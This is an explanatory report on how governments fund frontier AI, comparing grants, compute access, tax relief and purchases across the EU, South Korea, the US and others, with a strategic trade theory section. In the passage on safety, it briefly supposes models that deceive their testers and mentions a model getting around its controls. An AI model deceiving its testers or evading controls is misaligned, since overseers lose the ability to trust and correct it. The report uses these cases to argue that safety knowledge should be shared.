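# Government support for frontier AI: direct subsidies, public purchases and their effects on safety

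## What are direct and indirect support?

Government support for frontier AI is public action that helps companies build or sell the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Only a few companies, usually called developers, train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Many governments expect these models to matter for economic growth, military strength and public administration, and would rather have them made at home than depend on imports.

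Direct support is public money or resources given for developing a model: grants, free or cheap computing power, loans, equity (the state buys shares in the developer) and tax credits for research. Indirect support is public action that raises demand for what a developer sells: government purchases, promises to purchase later, subsidies to users and finance for foreign buyers. The distinction depends on whether developing a model or using it triggers the payment.

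### What developers spend money on

Frontier AI development consists of research, training and serving. Researchers look for better methods, mostly through experiments on smaller models, and many of these experiments produce nothing useful. Training applies the chosen methods at full scale. For weeks or months, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the numerical values, or weights, that make up the model. Serving means running the finished model to answer customers' requests. All three need compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity.

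Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, gives some idea of how an AI company divides its spending on compute. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, $2.38 billion of this went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The split is partly the outlet's estimate, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how much goes to each use.

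AI developers get money from customers and investors, and some companies are both. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Revenue from customers did not cover Anthropic's costs in 2025, when it took in nearly $4.6 billion and lost more than $8 billion on its operations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026, its operating loss fell to $693 million. Governments can provide either kind of funding. A grant funds a developer as an investment would, but without a claim on future profits, while a purchase adds to revenue.

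### One hundred million dollars, by two routes

Suppose a ministry has $100 million to spend on its domestic AI industry and chooses a grant. A developer proposes to train a model with certain properties, and the two sign an agreement with a budget and milestones. The developer must do the work it described, report its progress and account for the money, but it usually doesn't have to succeed. The ministry receives no service, though the agreement may give it published results, a licence to use the model or access to its weights. It may also get nothing directly and hope only for a stronger industry. If the training run fails, the ministry loses its money and the developer loses whatever it invested itself. The ministry pays in advance or as costs arise, so a grant can support a company that has no product yet.

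Suppose the ministry instead spends the same sum on a two-year contract for AI services. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes two common forms. The government can use the model through a cloud interface and pay for each token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, or it can pay for a private copy that runs in an environment it controls. Either way, the developer owes a working service, which civil servants can use as soon as it is running. The developer can't bill the ministry until the model is finished, so it and its investors have already borne the risk that training would fail. The ministry bears the risk that its staff may not use the tool, or that it may come to depend on a supplier that later raises the price. The developer is paid as the model is used, perhaps a year or more after it needed the money for training.

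The distinction is less clear in real agreements. A purchase contract with a guaranteed minimum lets the developer show a lender guaranteed revenue before it delivers anything, and a grant that pays only on completed milestones leaves the developer with some of the risk. It is hard to check how often governments use such terms for AI. Lu and colleagues mention contracts that the US and Australian governments signed with OpenAI, and note that the details of such deals often stay confidential.

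A purchase can still fund research, because the developer keeps whatever is left after paying to provide the service. On Anthropic's averages for the first half of 2026, a $100 million contract would cost about $15 million to serve and leave $85 million, or $66 million after partner fees and marketing. In the first half of 2025, the same contract would have left $12 million after serving costs. These are averages over all customers, and a government that wants its own secure installation would probably cost more to serve. Even so, within a year purchases went from covering little more than their own costs to being a serious source of development money.

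Neither form of support would cover much of a large frontier developer's costs. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $50 million a day in early 2026, so the ministry's whole budget would have covered about two days. But for a young developer without customers, $100 million paid on signing could determine whether it can train a model at all.

### Additionality

This raises the question of how much of the supported activity would not have happened without the support, known as the problem of additionality. If a developer planned to spend $1 billion on a training run, receives a $100 million grant and then spends $1.03 billion, only $30 million of the grant is additional. The other $70 million has replaced private money, and the developer's shareholders are better off by that amount. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the grant, and the developer, which knows the most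 about its own plans, has an incentive to call the grant indispensable.

Whether a government purchase adds to a developer's sales depends on what both the buyer and the developer would have done without it. The ministry might have bought the service anyway, whether or not the purchase was called industrial policy. The developer might also have sold the same capacity to somebody else. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". When a company in that position takes on a government customer, some of the new business displaces other customers, such as banks or software firms, and its total output rises only when more chips arrive. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so any effect of higher demand on investment comes with a delay.

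### Why a state would pay

A state may have several reasons to support a developer, and different reasons call for different instruments. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that a technology's importance alone does not justify attention from the highest levels of government. Machine guns are essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can make or buy them easily, so they need no special policy. The case for state action depends on an effect that firms or military units ignore when each follows its own interest.

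A developer's work can produce knowledge that benefits others. Economists call this a spillover, meaning an effect of one party's activity on others that isn't reflected in any price. For example, an engineer may leave a developer and use what she knows at a hospital software company, or a published method may save a competitor six months. The developer pays for the work but collects only part of the gain, so it does less of this work than would be best for the country. Ding and Dafoe give the historical example of American railways, whose owners could not charge for all the manufacturing and trade that the railways made possible. They consider this the most important strategic argument for AI, because its uses are so broad and its payoff so slow that private investors will struggle to capture most of the gains.

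That was in 2021, and investors have since become much more willing to invest. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's share sale could raise as much as $100 billion. This does not refute the argument, because private investment can be plentiful and still fall short of what would be best for society. But the state must now show which valuable work investors still leave undone. Showing that spillovers exist is not enough, since firms may still capture most of the gains from their own research. Ding and Dafoe cite research that found this in semiconductors.

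A state may also want profits at home. In an industry with few competitors, prices can stay well above costs, and a government may prefer that the resulting profits, wages and taxes accrue to its own country. Learning curves strengthen the attraction. A learning curve is the fall in cost, or rise in quality, as cumulative output or use grows. In its usual form the cost of the nth unit is

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b),

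where b measures how fast the producer learns. If every doubling of output cuts the cost by a fifth, the first unit costs 100, the second 80 and the fourth 64. A company with early sales then has lower costs than one that starts later, and a government can provide early sales by buying. Still, a company that expects to keep the whole benefit of its experience has good reason to sell cheaply at first without any help. The state's case needs something further: experience that leaks to others, a company that cannot borrow against future savings, or a foreign rival whose profits the state hopes to win.

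Falling costs alone are not evidence of a learning curve. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the company says this happened because it had bought the capacity in advance and demand then surged. Better chips or new research could produce a similar pattern.

Critics suspect that policies pursuing profits at home are often simply protectionism. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026), an economic study of innovation subsidies, describes a renewed debate over whether such policies are unjustified protection or raise welfare by correcting a market failure. One argument for the second view is that, in some industries, each new buyer makes a product more useful to other buyers but doesn't take that benefit into account.

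Security of supply is a separate matter. In the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. No single German importer had reason to consider the harm to the country from such a cut-off when deciding what to buy. A ministry that processes its case files with a foreign model has a milder form of the same problem, since the supplier is subject to another country's laws. The Bennett School (2026), a school of public policy at Cambridge, recommends supporting open-source models to reduce dependence on the foreign companies that lead in frontier AI.

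Finally, a state may want better public services. Lu and colleagues describe a Singaporean agency that uses a purchased model to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter, and report that it processes the data 62.5 times faster. That figure measures speed, not whether the agency serves people better. This aim is a reason to buy AI, but not to prefer a domestic seller. If the best model is foreign, buying it improves services but also makes the state more dependent on foreign suppliers. A state that gives all four reasons at once still has to decide which of them its spending should serve.

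### Support that fits neither class neatly

In a loan guarantee, the state promises a bank that it will repay a loan if the borrower cannot, which gets the borrower better terms. The state pays nothing at the start. If a $1 billion loan has a one in ten chance of default and the bank could recover half of it after a default, the expected cost to the state is $50 million, though the actual bill will be either nothing or $500 million. Whether a guarantee is direct or indirect support depends on who borrows. It is direct if the borrower is a developer building a training cluster, and indirect if the borrower is a hospital group buying AI services. If the loan is for a data centre that does both training and serving, any division between direct and indirect support is partly arbitrary.

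Permits and land involve little public money but can be worth a great deal to a company short of compute. When a government gives them to a particular developer, they work like cheap computing power and count as direct support. A general reform of planning law that any warehouse owner could use is hardly support for AI. In practice, governments combine such help with purchases. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds that the US government intends both to adopt AI widely in its own work and to remove obstacles to new infrastructure.

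Export finance is a loan or guarantee that helps a foreign customer buy from a domestic developer. It counts as indirect support because it raises demand, though the home government's agencies get no service from it. A defence ministry that commissions a special model pays for both development and use in a single contract. The two payments are best separated as far as the contract allows. A government can also build and run a model itself, which *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) calls public AI. This is an alternative to supporting a developer, unless the government hires one to do the work.

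Older trade agreements use these terms differently. The 1992 US–European agreement on large civil aircraft counted funding for general aeronautical research as indirect support (text in Enforcement and Compliance, *European Union Agreement On Trade In Large Civil Aircraft*).

### Why safety complicates the choice

The main question is when a state that wants frontier AI at home should pay for its development, and when it should pay for its use. On purely economic grounds, the state would compare the cost of each option with the knowledge, profits, security and services it brings. This comparison leaves out effects on safety, some of which favor the option that looks worse economically.

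In Ding and Dafoe's theory, an asset's strategic level equals its importance multiplied by the size of its externality (roughly, its spillovers) and by its "nationalization", meaning the degree to which one nation gains from the externality and its rivals do not. If any of the three terms is zero, the strategic level is zero. Publications in basic science are important and have large spillovers, but they score zero in Ding and Dafoe's simplified table because every country can read them. Ding and Dafoe add that such assets may still deserve government attention for their absolute benefits.

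A state that thinks in terms of trade will therefore want to keep valuable knowledge at home. This is difficult with AI, so the natural response is secrecy. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* argues that rivals can copy algorithms far more easily than precision manufacturing. Chinese firms, for example, have struggled to turn blueprints into commercial jets despite state support.

Knowledge about safety is worth more when it spreads. Suppose a developer discovers that a common training method produces models that deceive their testers. Keeping the discovery secret protects the developer's own customers, but sharing it with competitors lets them avoid the same failure. That benefits everyone the failure would have harmed, including people in the developer's own country when the competitor is foreign. This knowledge scores close to zero on the strategic formula because it is useful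 to everyone. Risk also spills over. If public money makes a developer move faster and take less care, much of the added danger falls on people outside the grant or contract.

The two kinds of knowledge are also hard to separate. An account of how a model got around its controls helps others build better controls, but it may also reveal how the model works or how to attack it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants US policymakers to require companies to tell the government about certain cases of severe misuse and other serious failures. The government would still have to decide whether to share that knowledge with the company's competitors, at home or abroad.

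## How do governments support frontier AI now?

Governments have seldom spent the full headline figure for a public AI programme. That figure is often the most the state will pay if every part of the plan goes ahead, and it sometimes includes private money that officials only hope to attract. The amount a government has legally committed is usually smaller, and the amount it has paid out is smaller still. Comparing programmes therefore requires knowing whether each headline figure is a maximum, a commitment or actual spending, whether it includes private money, what triggers payment, and who receives the money.

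Much of the support goes to companies that run data centres or make chips rather than to AI developers. Developers benefit from it only if compute becomes cheaper or easier to get.

### Free computing time in Europe

The European Union gives away some compute through a network of 19 AI Factories, which are public supercomputers suited to AI work, with staff who help companies use them. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the EU and the participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to these sites and to smaller partner centres. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the network and buys the machines on behalf of its members.

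EuroHPC JU spends public money to buy and run its machines, and developers benefit when they successfully apply for computing time on them. EuroHPC JU doesn't charge for this time, but it asks users to acknowledge the support in their publications, take part in events that spread the results, and submit a final report.

The amounts suit young companies. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, offers experienced users up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval in four working days. (A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI training.) An allocation of 50,000 hours would run 1,000 chips for about two days, which may be enough to adapt an existing model but is far too little to train a frontier one. Larger requests have to wait for fixed cut-off dates. Small and medium-sized AI companies get this time free, while other industrial users pay for what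 they use.

One EU programme, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, aims to produce a frontier model. The European Commission launched it in February 2026, inviting developers to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June, the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA. The Italian company Domyn leads the group, which will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

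EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner direct support in the form of computing time. The award was up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for one year, equivalent to using the whole network for about nine days. EUROPA can meet the 400-billion-parameter threshold and still produce a model well behind the best, because parameter count measures a model's size rather than its ability. That ability can't be known until EUROPA has trained the model.

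### The gigafactories

The EU's larger plan is to get companies to build up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres several times the size of its present AI Factories. EuroHPC JU opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026 with a headline figure of €30 billion. The EU and national governments would together provide "up to €10 billion" of that, and the other two thirds is private investment that has not yet been made.

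The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, gives the funding ceiling for each project in the call's two lots. Lot 1 covers up to four projects, each of which can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million more in a second. Lot 2 covers up to three larger projects, each with limits of €200 million and €800 million in the two phases. The EU therefore contributes at most €5 billion, and the host countries match it.

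Only €1 billion of the EU's share belongs to the first phase. This is probably the roughly €1 billion that Stan (2026) describes as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The rest depends on later decisions. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), most of the public money will come from the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028. The plan has also shrunk. The Commission at first wanted to invest €20 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, a Czech report on the delays.

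Each consortium chooses how to receive the public money. EuroHPC JU explained the options in guidance written before the call, and the call documents prevail where they differ. Under the capital option, the EU and the host country pay upfront towards chips, memory, networking and cooling, but not towards the building. Under the purchase option, they make regular payments for guaranteed computing time over about five years. Either way, they receive a share of the capacity for five years. Under the guidance, the host country can cover at most 17% of eligible spending on computing equipment and is expected to contribute at least as much as the EU, so public money could cover at most 34%.

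EuroHPC JU wants the two options to have equal value once the project's cost of capital enters the calculation. If the capital contribution is C and the cost of capital is r, five equal payments at the end of each year have the same value when each is

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−5)).

Suppose C is €500 million and r is 8%. The yearly payment is then about €125 million, and the total about €626 million. A government that can borrow at 3% would value those payments at €574 million today, so the purchase option costs it about €74 million more. In return, it pays for computing time as it receives it and avoids putting money into a data centre that may never open. (A consortium can still ask for early payment, but it has to provide a bank guarantee.)

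Whether a gigafactory counts as direct or indirect support depends on whether governments use their computing time to train models or to run finished ones. Legally, the support is a purchase, and EuroHPC JU describes the public side as an "anchor customer", but the state is buying compute, not the services of a finished model. The guidance lets each member state allocate the computing time it receives. Until governments decide, it is only clear that the programme makes direct support possible on a larger scale.

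The immediate recipients are mostly infrastructure companies. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists telecoms operators including Telefónica, Orange and Telia among the likely bidders, and describes Deutsche Telekom as still wary of the economics. The Spanish consortium also includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Much of the money would then go to chip makers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the consortia can get hardware.

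No consortium has received any of this money. The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had extended it to 3 December, after no bids had come in. Bidders for large contracts may well wait until the last days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that nobody was interested. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027, because member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. This second delay is more informative because it shows that some governments had not yet secured their share of the funding, which was supposed to reassure private investors.

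That notice kept the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December. The Commission still planned to choose winners in early 2027, and the sites would have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. On that schedule, the first gigafactory could open in the second half of 2028.

### South Korea's contest

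South Korea began a national AI foundation model project in June 2025 to produce a Korean model at least 95% as good as the world's leading ones. In August the science ministry picked five teams to support, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI. The budget was 200 billion won, or about $150 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*. The ministry planned to evaluate the models periodically and stop supporting the weaker teams until two remained.

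Most of the support comes in kind. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* puts a team's first allocation at 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 older H100s. Renting 1,000 GPUs for one team in the second half of 2025 cost 31 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*, which also lists labour costs as something the state would help pay for. The government also bought training data, including 10 billion won's worth of datasets from bodies such as the National Archives and another 20 billion won's worth of broadcast video, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

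SK Telecom and Naver Cloud competed in the project while also holding contracts to supply it with GPUs, which the state rented for their competitors to use. Neither received GPU support for its own team in 2025, though both would become eligible later. Such a company can gain from the programme even if its model loses, and counting the rental budget as money for developers overlooks what suppliers gain.

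Naver lost its place before the second round, and the startup Motif Technologies joined. Digital Today lists Motif's package as 768 B200 chips, 1.75 billion won for building and processing its own data, and 10 billion won for shared data. On 18 August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif too and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif had done well on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The evaluation matters a great deal in this kind of contest because a team that misses the cut loses its chips even if its approach was promising.

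Each surviving team was to get 1,000 B200s. Money Today (2026) puts the rental budget at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team, or 120 billion won in total. The allocation grew from one round to the next but remains small by frontier standards. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending more than one team's entire rental budget on compute every day.

The models have not come close to the target either. Money Today compares a score of 47 on one index with 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to the government, a model needed more than 57 to reach 95% of the frontier. The frontier keeps advancing, so a team that reaches last year's target may be no nearer to this year's.

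By autumn the government had begun to doubt the project's design. The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) describes a review of whether to hold the final evaluation, and a proposal to create a separate company that would build a frontier model. On 29 September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that the project would continue and that Korea should pursue frontier AI alongside it. The ministry said it had not decided to end the project or to create the company.

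The South Korean government is also buying chips. The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes a plan to spend about 1.46 trillion won, or $1.1 billion, on 13,000 GPUs and place them with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. This spending is twelve times the latest rental budget for the three remaining developers. Unlike rented time, the chips will remain available if the contest ends, and the government can assign them to a different developer.

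### Cheap rental, tax relief and shares

The funding figures in the rest of this section are the ones governments stated when they announced each programme. Some may have changed since.

India pays part of the rent for each hour that approved startups, researchers and developers use GPUs from private cloud companies. This subsidy is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which also covers data, training and startup finance. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for the mission over five years. That is the budget for the whole mission, not the amount Indian developers have received.

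Japan has subsidised both AI computing facilities and model training. In April 2024 its economy ministry approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies to build computing facilities, which may serve any customer. Most of the money was for the cloud company Sakura Internet. A separate programme called GENIAC covers part of what Japanese developers spend on compute to train models.

Tax relief is available to any company that qualifies, without officials choosing the recipients. An American law of July 2025 again lets companies deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they incur it, where the previous rules spread the deduction over five years. Under the old rules, a profitable company with $1 billion of qualifying research could deduct only $100 million in the first year. It can now deduct the full amount, which cuts that year's tax bill by a further $189 million at the US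 corporate rate of 21%. Most of this benefit comes from timing, since the old rules would have allowed the same deductions later. A company with no taxable profit gets little from the change at first, so the relief is worth more to Google, which has large profits from other businesses, than to a young developer that makes a loss. The law does not cap the relief, so its cost to the government depends on how much research companies do.

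In the best-known recent equity purchase, the US government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It used $5.7 billion in grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The deal mostly changed the terms of existing support. The government got shares for money it had planned to give away, rather than spending another $8.9 billion on top of the grants.

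Loans can support AI developers even more indirectly. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent $1 billion to help Constellation, an electricity company, restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the power for its data centres. The loan may help AI by adding to the electricity supply, but one would have to trace several contracts to find out how much it benefited anyone training a model.

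The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, mainly offers access to government computers and data. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI-assisted research, but it appropriated no money. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which stated an intent to collaborate. The mission could involve both direct support, such as letting a developer train on government data or machines, and purchases, such as a national laboratory paying for a developer's models.

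### Government purchases

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. When the department published the terms of OpenAI's agreement a month earlier, it had obligated just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling. The rest depended on the department's later orders. Many reports added up the four ceilings and described the total as an $800 million purchase, which is misleading.

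These agreements are hard to classify as either subsidies or purchases. The department expects to use the results, as a buyer would, but OpenAI's agreement was for prototypes, and the money came from the department's research and development budget. Adapting frontier models to military and administrative tasks is partly development and partly use. Anthropic and the department later had a dispute over the conditions of use.

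The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, obtained much lower prices. Under the GSA's OneGov programme, OpenAI agreed in August 2025 to supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week. Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents over 18 months.

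At these prices the government pays almost nothing. If a hundred agencies had taken OpenAI's offer, the company would have earned $100, while paying to serve every user and perhaps turning away customers who pay more. In return, it gets a large group of civil servants who learn to work with its product, and a good position when the introductory price ends. In the first year of a OneGov agreement, the developer is therefore subsidising the government, though the agreement still supports the developer indirectly by increasing use of its models.

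Other governments publish less about their purchases. Lu and colleagues describe Australia's 12-month agreement with OpenAI and a partnership that France and Germany announced in November 2025 with the French developer Mistral AI and the German software company SAP. The partnership will supply AI systems for public administration from data centres in Europe, and a board of Europeans will oversee them. The two governments are both buying a service and supporting a European developer, but without a published price it is impossible to tell how much they are paying to support the developer.

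### Promises to buy, vouchers and export finance

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated specification. In November 2025 the British government announced one worth up to £100 million for AI hardware. The government would be the first customer for British startups whose chips reach the required performance, and would pay nothing if none do. The money would go to chip makers, and British AI developers would benefit only if the new chips turn out to be better or cheaper than those they can already buy.

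China puts more weight on getting AI used. In August 2025 its State Council published the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan sets targets and instructs ministries and local governments, but it has no single budget. Local governments supply much of the money. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Small developers can use the vouchers to train models, and other businesses can use them to run finished models, so the vouchers can be direct or indirect support.

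Chinese public bodies also coordinate what they buy. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) describe this for robots, a national priority in China's plan for 2026 to 2030. China combines coordinated procurement with platforms that gather data from robots at many sites, so each purchase brings the seller revenue and can also supply data for improving the next generation. They contrast this with the United States, where many separate buyers choose among competing platforms. Their example concerns machines in factories and warehouses, and it doesn't show that Chinese ministries buy language models in the same way.

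The American AI Exports Program is meant to increase sales abroad. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help from existing agencies, such as the Export-Import Bank. The order gave the programme no fund of its own. Companies would be paid when an agency approved finance for a particular deal, and the chip seller could easily receive more of the money than the model developer.

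### The instruments compared

| Programme | Class | What triggers payment or access | Who receives it | Sum | Position at date shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | Direct when used for training | Approved application for computing time | Mainly small AI companies and researchers | Over €2.6 billion committed | Operating or being set up, 2026 |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Direct | Winning a competition | Developer (EUROPA consortium) | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Winner chosen, June 2026 |
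| EU gigafactories | Mixed | Building the site, or supplying computing time | Data-centre consortia | Ceiling of €10 billion in public money | Bidding open, no awards, November 2026 |
| South Korea's model project | Direct | Surviving each evaluation | Developers, and the firms that rent out GPUs | Original budget 200 billion won; latest GPU rental about 120 billion won | Three teams left, under review, September 2026 |
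| South Korea's GPU purchase | Direct when used for training | Buying the chips | Chip makers; three cloud companies host the GPUs | About 1.46 trillion won planned | Under way, May 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Mostly direct | Hour of approved GPU use | Cloud companies; users pay less | Budget of about 104 billion rupees | Approved, March 2024 |
| Japan's compute support | Direct, partly through data centres | Building a facility, or training a model | Cloud companies and developers | Ceiling of 72.5 billion yen for facilities | Approved, April 2024 |
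| US research deduction | Direct | Domestic research spending | Any company with taxable profit | No ceiling | Law, July 2025 |
| US stake in Intel | Upstream of both | Purchase of shares | Chip maker | $8.9 billion, mostly existing grants | Agreed, August 2025 |
| US loan to Constellation | Upstream of both | Restarting a reactor | Electricity company | $1 billion loan | Agreed, November 2025 |
| Genesis Mission | Mixed | Access to data and machines, or later contracts | Laboratories and developers | None in the order | Agreements announced, December 2025 |
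| US defence agreements | Mixed | Orders for prototypes and services | Four developers | Ceiling of $200 million each | Announced, July 2025 |
| OneGov agreements | Indirect | An agency signing up | Developers, at a nominal price | $1 or less per agency | Announced, August and September 2025 |
| UK advance market commitment | Upstream of both | A chip meeting the specification | Chip maker | Ceiling of £100 million | Announced, November 2025 |
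| Shanghai compute vouchers | Mixed | Renting compute | Small developers and other businesses | 600 million yuan announced | Announced, July 2025 |
| American AI Exports Program | Indirect | Approval of finance for a foreign sale | Foreign buyers and US sellers | No fund of its own | Ordered, July 2025 |

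## What does strategic trade theory say about AI subsidies?

Several of these programmes aim to win business that would otherwise go to foreign companies. Economists have traditionally been sceptical of that aim. Where many firms compete, prices stay close to costs, and a government that subsidises exports is mostly paying foreigners to buy its goods. Strategic trade theory, which dates from the early 1980s, covers industries with only a few competitors, where prices can stay well above costs. There, a subsidy can sometimes shift enough profit from a foreign firm to a home firm to leave the home country better off, even after taxpayers have paid for it.

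The best-known version is *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984). In its model, one home firm and one foreign firm make identical products and sell them all in a third country. Governments announce subsidies first, and then each firm decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given.

### A worked example

Suppose the home firm sells x units and the foreign firm sells y. The price is 100 − x − y, and each unit costs 40 to make. (For AI, a unit could be a fixed amount of work that a model does for a company in a country with no frontier developer.) The home firm earns x × (60 − x − y). For any given y, this is largest when

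x = (60 − y) / 2.

The foreign firm faces the same problem, so y = (60 − x) / 2. Both conditions hold only when each firm sells 20. The price is then 60, and each firm earns 20 on each of its 20 units, or 400 in total.

Now the home government pays its firm s for every unit sold. This works like a cut in the firm's costs, so its best output becomes (60 + s − y) / 2, while the foreign firm's rule stays the same. Solving the two together gives

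x = (60 + 2s) / 3 and y = (60 − s) / 3.

With a subsidy of 15 per unit, the home firm sells 30 units and the foreign firm 15, at a price of 55. The home firm earns 900, but 450 of that is the subsidy, so the home country nets 450, which is 50 more than without the subsidy. The foreign firm's profit falls to 225. No other subsidy does better, because with a subsidy of s per unit the country nets (60 + 2s)(60 − s) / 9, which peaks at s = 15.

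The extra 50 comes from the foreign firm cutting its output. Without a subsidy, the home firm could announce that it would produce 30 units, but its rival would have no reason to believe it, because if the rival did cut back to 15, the home firm would earn most by producing 22.5. The subsidy makes 30 the home firm's best choice, and the rival knows this. Brander and Spencer's case for a subsidy therefore depends on the home firm having a foreign rival to displace.

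Governments rarely pay AI developers by the unit exported, and World Trade Organization rules prohibit export subsidies on goods. But the same reasoning can apply to research subsidies, as Spencer and Brander (1983) argued in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*.

### When the other state subsidises too

A foreign government can do the same sums. If it pays its own firm t per unit, the home country's net gain becomes

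(60 + 2s − t)(60 − s − t) / 9,

and the best home subsidy is (60 − t) / 4. The foreign government's best reply has the same form, so the two subsidies settle at 12 each. Each firm then sells 24 units at a price of 52. Each country nets 24 × 12 = 288, well below the 400 it had when neither government paid anything.

| Subsidy per unit (home, foreign) | Sales (home, foreign) | Price | Home country nets | Foreign country nets | Buyers' gain |
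|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 20, 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 15, 0 | 30, 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 | 1,012.5 |
| 12, 12 | 24, 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 | 1,152 |

Neither government can improve its position by stopping alone. If the home government stops while the foreign one still pays 12, the home country nets only 256. The two could agree to stop together, but each would then be tempted to start again, because subsidizing alone would raise its country's total from 400 to 450.

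When both governments subsidise, buyers gain 352 and the two exporting countries together lose 224. The buyers' gain is the increase in the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. A country without a frontier developer may therefore be happy to let other countries subsidise their developers, as long as it trusts its suppliers.

In *AI and International Trade* (2017), Goldfarb and Trefler expected retaliation. In their view, AI meets all the conditions that Marc Busch, a scholar of trade disputes, had identified as likely to cause a trade war. The United States, China, South Korea, Japan, India and the EU already support AI in some form, so the bottom row of the table is a better guide than the middle one.

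### If firms compete on price

Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly* (1986) that the recommendation can reverse when firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities.

Suppose the two products differ a little, so that a firm which charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each firm sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Each unit still costs 40. Without subsidies, both firms charge 60, and each sells 40 units and earns 800. A home subsidy of 15 per unit leads the home firm to cut its price to 52, and the foreign firm responds by cutting its own to 58. The home firm now sells 54 units, but after deducting the subsidy, the country earns only 12 on each, or 648 in total, which is 152 less than without the subsidy. With a small export tax of 2.7 per unit, both firms would raise their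 prices and the home country would earn about 804, slightly more than with no policy.

The result depends on how the rival firm reacts to the subsidy. In the first model, the rival cuts its output, which leaves more of the market to the subsidised firm. In the second, it cuts its price to compete.

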